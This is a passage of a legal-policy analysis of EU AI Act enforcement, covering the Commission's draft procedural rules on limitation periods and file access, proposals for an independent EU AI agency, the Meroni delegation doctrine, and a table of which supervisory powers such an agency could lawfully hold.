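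The reply avoided one problem but created another, because an act outside both articles would also have escaped the controls that Parliament, the Council and the member states have under them. Yet the decision would have determined when thousands of companies had to start obeying the law. The legislature had already let the Commission choose the start date of the Entry/Exit System, a database of travellers crossing the EU's borders, but that law listed conditions, such as a successful test of the system. "Adequate" support is a much more open-ended condition, and a company that disagreed with the Commission would have had little basis for a court challenge. The fixed final dates would have limited the harm, because the Commission could only have made the rules apply earlier.

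The legislature dropped the idea and set the dates itself. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Denmark welcomed definitive deadlines and Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Parliament's draft report also wanted fixed dates, according to interface. Under the final text, the rules will start on the Commission's fallback dates, December 2027 and August 2028, which were the latest its proposal allowed.

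### The draft rules on procedure

On 12 October 2026, the Commission published a draft of the implementing act that the legislature had left to it. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the consultation ran until 9 November and that the Commission planned to adopt the act before the end of the year. The draft describes the competence under Article 75 as the Commission's, which is legally correct, although the amendment calls it the AI Office's.

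Article 75c gives the AI Office five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, but leaves the implementing act to specify what interrupts that period. Under the draft act, six kinds of investigative step would each restart the five years, up to a maximum of ten. For a breach that ended in March 2027, the period would normally run out in March 2032. If the Commission took one of those steps in March 2031, it could still fine the company until March 2036.

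Competition law has similar rules, but its legislature wrote the list of interrupting steps and the ten-year limit into the law. Here the Commission is drafting the rules on how long it may pursue a company. The legislature expressly asked it to, and a ten-year limit that matches competition law would be hard to call unreasonable. For fines on model makers, by contrast, the AI Act sets no limitation period, and the Commission introduced one in the procedural rules it adopted in the summer. Companies are unlikely to complain about that, since without it the Commission could have fined them at any time.

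Access to the file may cause more disputes. Under the draft, companies could see the evidence against them only through outside advisers, such as lawyers, which protects other firms' business secrets. But the evidence may depend on how a company's system behaves, which its own engineers know best. Article 75d requires the AI Office to respect the rights of defence "fully", so a company could ask the EU courts to annul a fine if its advisers could not understand a test without showing it to those engineers.

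## Proposals for an independent EU agency for AI

The AI Office could have been a separate body from the start. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act left enforcement to national authorities, with a board to coordinate them, and had no rules on general-purpose models. In November 2022 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, the two members of Parliament in charge of the bill, proposed replacing the board with an AI Office. According to PYMNTS's *MEPs Push For New Office To Enforce The EU's AI Rulebook*, the office would have had its own legal personality, funding and staff, and would have answered to Parliament and the Council.

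### The office Parliament wanted

*Foundations for the Future* (2021) had already outlined an EU agency, independent of the Commission, that would follow developments in AI and propose additions to the list of high-risk systems. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, welcomed the 2022 plan in *The case for an EU AI Agency*. It wanted a central body of experts that could take binding decisions on technical standards and help small firms find funding.

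On 14 June 2023 Parliament adopted its position on the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Under that position, as Parliament summarises it, the AI Office was to be an independent EU body based in Brussels.

By 21 November 2023 the negotiators had moved away from an independent agency. IAPP's *European Parliament tackles governance angle of proposed AI Act* (2023) describes a compromise in which an AI Office would oversee enforcement but the member states would carry out its tasks. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on 8 December. Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement* reports that a leaked draft placed the Office inside the Commission with its own budget line, and that officials were still discussing how much autonomy it should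 have. In January 2024 the Commission made the Office part of DG CONNECT.

The reasons for not creating an independent agency have to be inferred from several sources. According to Competition Policy International's *EU Looks To Create AI Definition & Data Act Amendments*, conservative members of Parliament and some governments had resisted any AI enforcement agency, and DIGITAL SME mentions budget concerns. Speed probably mattered too. In its Decision, the European Commission wrote that the Office had to start work urgently, before the AI Act was adopted. The Commission can set up a department by its own decision, whereas a new agency needs premises, a board and staff before it can start work.

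The office proposed in Parliament in 2022 would have raised few problems under *Meroni*, because its main tasks were to support national authorities and settle disputes between them. An agency that took over the AI Office's present powers would raise more. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to assess by August 2028 whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources, and by August 2029 whether the EU needs an agency.

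### What the current proposals would create

Georgios Pavlidis, a law professor in Cyprus, has made the most direct case for an agency devoted to AI in *Guardians of the Digital Frontier* (2024). He models it on the European Central Bank, which since 2014 has supervised the most important banks itself and left most of the others to national authorities. An AI agency would likewise supervise high-risk entities directly and help national authorities with the rest. Pavlidis defends this under the principle of subsidiarity, which lets the EU act only where the member states cannot do the job well enough alone.

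The comparison with the ECB is weaker than it looks, because the Treaties name the ECB and allow the Council to give it supervisory tasks, but do neither for an AI agency. The 2024 paper also does not deal with *Meroni*. After the AI Office was set up, Pavlidis (2025), in *From the AI Act to a European AI Agency*, asked whether a stronger body was still warranted, and argued that one would also help the EU to secure its technological sovereignty. That aim is in tension with independence, because an American company would have some reason to doubt the impartiality of a regulator that the EU had created partly to reduce its dependence on American companies.

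Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compare a Commission department, an agency, and a department working alongside one or more agencies. They prefer the third option. Later in the article they call an agency "potentially more effective", because it would be freer from the Commission's political agenda and could issue binding decisions. They cite the European Medicines Agency as an example, although that agency only gives an opinion on the most important question, whether to authorise a medicine.

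They also warn that an agency could drift away from the Commission's policy, lose touch with the other institutions, or limit its workload by declaring that only "pure AI" falls within its remit. They suggest, among other remedies, that the Commission keep a unit that duplicates part of the agency's work. That could work, but it would need more of the specialists who are already hard to hire.

The most detailed plan is from Kai Zenner, who heads the office of the German MEP Axel Voss, and Maria Koomen, an independent analyst. Zenner and Koomen (2026), in *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap*, count 171 EU digital laws and 315 bodies that help to run them at EU level. They propose three steps:

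1. A forum in which the existing regulators coordinate their work, from 2027.
2. A Digital Enforcement Agency, during the EU budget period from 2028 to 2034. It would enforce the AI Act and the laws on large platforms, and step in on some data protection cases.
3. A Treaty change that would allow fully independent enforcement agencies for the whole digital market.

The second step would convert an existing body, the European Health and Digital Executive Agency, which manages EU spending programmes. Zenner and Koomen chose it because it has offices, accountants and personnel procedures, and because no government or profession is likely to fight to keep it as it is. In their summary, they promise reform without a new agency or a standalone legislative proposal. But they also explain that an executive agency may not enforce the law against companies, so the legislature would have to pass a founding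 act under Article 114 and amend each digital law. Legally, the converted body would be a new agency.

The Commission would still decide which models belong in the systemic-risk class. The new agency would investigate, inspect and audit, and its executive board would rule on infringements and impose fines. Zenner and Koomen argue that *Meroni* permits this if the law defines the powers in technical terms, sets objective triggers and allows full judicial review. They rely on the 2014 short-selling judgment and on the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), which the EU created in 2024 and which will directly supervise 40 financial groups and can fine them. The short-selling judgment is good authority. AMLA is some evidence that such powers are lawful, but it reflects the view of Parliament and the Council rather than a court ruling.

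Mario Mariniello of Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, proposed a similar division in *It is time for an independent European Digital Authority* (2025). Five months later, Bruegel's *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026) recommended an agency for the Digital Services Act but not, for now, for the AI Act, because the rules on AI were still changing and the Commission would lose the experts who help it draft new ones. Zenner and Koomen reply that the relevant parts of the Act will have been in force for two years when the next budget period begins.

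Bruegel nevertheless considers the *Meroni* risk lower for the AI Act than for the EU's law on digital competition, because the AI Act is mainly product regulation and leaves its enforcer little discretion. This argument holds for the duty to document a model but is much weaker for the duty to reduce systemic risk, and Bruegel itself lists the assessment of companies' safeguards among the discretionary powers.

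Plans that leave designation to the Commission and everything afterwards to an agency divide the work almost backwards for frontier models, because the Commission would keep the easier decision and the agency would get the harder one. Determining whether a model passed 10^25 operations is mostly arithmetic, while deciding whether one successful hospital attack in 200 attempts is too many is a political choice.

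### Trade pressure and a political Commission

The main argument for independence is that trade interests could influence the Commission's decisions. The Commission negotiates the EU's trade agreements, and most of the leading frontier models come from the United States. Bruegel reports that in 2021 the Commission suspended work on a digital tax after American pressure. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU needs European digital agency to close enforcement gap, experts say*, mentions reports that the trade commissioner lobbied in 2025 to delay an antitrust penalty against Google, for fear of upsetting a trade truce. However, Euronews has also reported an €890 million fine on Google when new American tariffs loomed.

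Bruegel uses a small game to explain how an agency would help. The EU gains something by enforcing its rules, and the United States loses a little less when the rules hit its companies. A tariff hurts both sides, and costs the EU more than enforcement is worth. With invented numbers, the results look like this:

| | US imposes a tariff | US does not |
|---|---|---|
| **EU enforces** | EU −2, US −6 | EU +3, US −2 |
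| **EU does not enforce** | EU −5, US −4 | EU 0, US 0 |

A tariff always lowers the United States' payoff by 4, so without threats it would not impose one, and the EU would enforce its rules. If the United States convinces everyone that enforcement will bring a tariff, the Commission gets −2 by enforcing and 0 by giving way, so it gives way. If an agency enforces the rules whatever the Commission wants, the threat no longer gains the United States anything, and carrying it out would leave the United States with −6 instead of −2. Bruegel's 2025 article calls handing enforcement to such an agency "burning the bridge".

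The game depends on the American government eventually caring about its own losses. If it imposed the tariff anyway, the EU would get −2, whereas a Commission free to give way would have got 0. Bruegel accepts that retaliation might happen but expects that it could not last. The United States could also press the Commission to propose an amendment to the AI Act, which the agency would have to follow if it passed.

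A political Commission might also enforce too much. Bruegel found that official Commission documents on digital policy used the words "protect European" an average of 4 times a year from 2000 to 2019 and 48 times a year since. This is a crude measure, but it suggests that foreign companies might have reason to worry about excessive enforcement.

As Bruegel admits, there is little direct evidence that the Commission has enforced these laws badly. It is hard to prove that officials should have opened a case when they did not. Research on other regulators gives some support to the case for independence. One study that Bruegel cites, of competition authorities in 30 countries, found that formally independent ones had a better reputation for quality. Two others found that the benefit disappears if independence exists only on paper. Another found that American bank regulators were 44.7% less likely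 to act against banks that lobbied them. Several of those regulators are formally independent, so this also shows the limits of independence.

Expertise is a weaker argument for an agency. Agencies tend to employ more technical staff than ministries, but an AI agency would recruit from the same small group of people as the AI Office, and Zenner and Koomen expect it to take most of its staff from the Commission. Independence could also help by separating the officials who test models from those who promote AI.

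### Responsibility, cost and delay

Bruegel presents it as an advantage that an agency can act as a "lightning rod", taking the blame for unpopular decisions that elected politicians would rather avoid. This closely matches what the Court objected to in *Meroni*, an actual transfer of responsibility. If an agency took a model away from hundreds of hospitals and turned out to be wrong, voters could not remove anyone responsible, and the Commission could truthfully say that it had no part in the decision.

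Zenner and Koomen would require the agency's chair to appear before Parliament, and would add an independent oversight board and an internal board of appeal. They concede that these arrangements would reduce the constitutional tension but not fully resolve it. Similar reporting duties helped persuade the German Constitutional Court to accept the Single Resolution Board in 2019.

The agency's cost would be modest compared with the EU budget, but not compared with the AI Office. Zenner and Koomen estimate that it would need 450 to 500 staff, based on AMLA's ratio of about ten per supervised company, and that 140 of them would work on general-purpose models and data. The AI Office's safety unit had just over 40 staff this year, according to Pisonero Hernández. Zenner and Koomen would fund part of the agency with fees from the companies. The AI Act does not charge model makers a fee, so the legislature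 would have to introduce one. After the TikTok judgment, it would be wise to have the calculation method set out in a delegated act.

Delay is the more serious objection. AMLA expects to need about four years from its creation in June 2024 to become fully operational. If the legislature waited for the August 2029 review and then took 18 months to pass a law, an AI agency with the same timetable would be ready in early 2035. This is one reason Zenner and Koomen want to settle the matter in the current budget negotiations. Even under their plan, the Commission would have to supervise frontier models for several years with staff who knew they were about to move.

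National governments and the Commission also have reason to object, since both would lose powers. Bertuzzi notes that reluctance to give up powers has stopped earlier attempts to centralise digital enforcement.

### One agency, power by power

The table assumes that the legislature overcomes these obstacles and creates an AI agency by regulation under Article 114. The agency has legal personality and an executive board appointed in the same way as AMLA's, and companies can challenge its binding acts in the EU courts. It takes over the AI Office's powers over frontier models as the AI Act now defines them, and the table shows which of these powers it could probably keep. "Endorsement" means that the Commission can replace the agency's assessment with its own and is responsible for the result, as it was with Banco Popular.

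| Power | Could the agency hold it? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Request documents (Article 91) | Alone | The direct investigations of ESMA and AMLA; the 2014 short-selling judgment |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | Alone | The EMA's assessments; the 2021 judgment on energy regulators |
| Classify a model above the computing threshold | Alone | *Meroni*, on powers under objective criteria |
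| Designate a model below the threshold | With endorsement | The 2024 Banco Popular judgment |
| Set the acceptable level of risk for all companies | Not without Treaty change | The 2012 sea-border judgment, together with *Meroni* |
| Judge whether one model's risk is acceptable | With endorsement | *Pfizer*; Banco Popular |
| Restrict a model for a few months in an emergency | Alone, if the law lists the conditions | ESMA's power over short selling |
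| Order a withdrawal (Article 93) | With endorsement | Banco Popular |
| Fine a company for withholding documents or access | Alone, if the law limits how the agency sets the amount | The fining powers of ESMA and AMLA |
| Fine a company for reducing a systemic risk too little | With endorsement | Banco Popular, by analogy |

The powers to request documents and run tests are legally the safest, because the agency would be gathering facts and a judge could check whether it needed a document or ran a test properly. The legislature would do well to tighten Article 92, which sets no minimum level of danger for an evaluation. If it wanted more caution, it could copy the procedure for the EMA's safety studies, in which the EMA orders a study and the Commission later confirms or withdraws the order.

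Two rows in the table would change if the legislature rewrote the Act. If Annex XIII set fixed values for its criteria, the agency could probably designate smaller models on its own. Article 93 lacks the time limit and list of factors that helped ESMA keep its power in 2014. A restriction that lapsed after three months and addressed a danger named in the law would have a good chance of being lawful without endorsement, while a permanent withdrawal under a vague article would have a poor chance.

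Fines need to be split according to whether the finding behind them requires weighing public interests. If a company refuses to hand over its test logs, nobody has to weigh public interests to see that it broke the law. If Ostrel, the invented company whose model helped novices to hack a replica hospital network, were fined for weak safeguards, somebody would first have to decide that a 12% success rate was too high. Bruegel treats fines as technical where clear criteria limit the amount, but those criteria don't cover the judgment about risk on which such a fine depends.

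The only power the agency could not hold under the present Treaties is setting the acceptable level of risk for everyone. If that level is an essential element of the Act, Commission endorsement would not solve the problem, because the Commission could not adopt such a rule either. The agency could still draft rules on how to measure the risk, which the Commission could adopt as a delegated act if the legislature allowed it. Parliament and the Council could also set the level in the law itself, leaving the agency only to apply it.

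In its 2025 ABLV judgment, the Court let the Single Resolution Board decide without anyone else's endorsement not to rescue a bank. By analogy, an AI agency could probably drop a case on its own authority but, oddly, could not finish the hardest ones without the Commission.

### Where scholars would draw the line

Bruegel, and Zenner and Koomen, want the agency itself to decide on infringements and remedies, which would move several of the endorsement rows to "alone". Bruegel also claims that *Meroni* "has been superseded". The 2014 judgment gives some support for this, as does Repasi's view that an agency may hold everyday powers if the law defines them precisely. But *Meroni* is unlikely to have been superseded, since the Court of Justice applied it to decide the Banco Popular case in 2024.

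Supporters of an agency could answer that saving a bank affects national budgets and financial stability, while an order against one model is a smaller matter. The Court referred to "fundamental issues of the policy area", which leaves room for an agency to make lesser choices. This argument would be reasonable for an order restricting a single feature, but harder to make for the withdrawal of a model that hospitals and many European software firms depend on.

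Van Ooik would draw the line more strictly and allow agencies no real discretion without a Treaty change. Simoncini, whom Zenner and Koomen discuss, objects instead that the judges have approved a constitutional change that no voter or parliament chose. On this view, the problem would remain even if every new agency won its case in court.

Bruegel suggests testing whether the agency's decisions stay within set bounds or begin to set precedents and so resemble rulemaking. This test is helpful, but an AI agency would find it hard to pass. Once the agency first decided that a 12% success rate was too high, every other company would know where the limit lies, whatever the agency called the decision.

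### Whether endorsement would defeat the purpose

The trade argument for an independent agency conflicts with the legal one. The trade argument works only if the Commission cannot stop enforcement, but the Banco Popular judgment allows an agency to prepare highly discretionary decisions only if the Commission can change them. If the agency's decisions needed the Commission's endorsement, the American government could still threaten the Commission when it decided whether to endorse them, so the link between trade and enforcement would remain.

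Much of the benefit of an independent agency would remain even if the Commission took the final decision. Pressure on a regulator works best early and out of public view, when officials are deciding whether to open a case or ask for a document, and the agency would control those steps. By the time a proposal to withdraw a model reached the Commission, the agency would have prepared a file, test results and a draft order. The law could also require the Commission to publish its reasons for refusing, as it must when it departs from the European Medicines Agency's opinion on a medicine. A commissioner could still give in to a tariff threat, but would then have to publish a technical excuse that the AI agency's experts could contradict.

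The legislature could go further and count the Commission's silence as approval, which would make it harder to stall a case by not acting on it. But this would fit badly with the 2024 judgment, in which the endorsement was the binding act and the Commission was accountable for it.

A bigger difficulty is whether the Commission would have enough staff who could assess the file. Zenner and Koomen would move roughly 350 posts out of its enforcement teams, leaving the Commission only the staff who work on policy and designation. If too few of them understood the tests, endorsement would become the formality that critics saw in the one-page decision on Banco Popular. If the Commission kept a second team of testers, as Novelli and colleagues suggest, the EU would pay twice for the same scarce skills. A small team might be enough, because the Commission would have weeks to consider most cases and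 would mainly have to judge whether the risk was worth accepting.

A Treaty change would remove the need for endorsement, but all 27 member states would have to agree to it and ratify it. Zenner and Koomen propose it as their last step and call its prospects an open question. It would also not answer the argument in *Pfizer*, because voters still could not remove an expert whom the Treaties allowed to set the acceptable risk.

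Parliament and the Council could let the agency act alone in some cases by making more of the choices themselves. They could, for example, name the dangerous abilities that justify a three-month restriction and the test result that triggers it. The tests would become outdated quickly, however, and even the 2026 amendment, which was fast for the EU, took about eight months from proposal to law.
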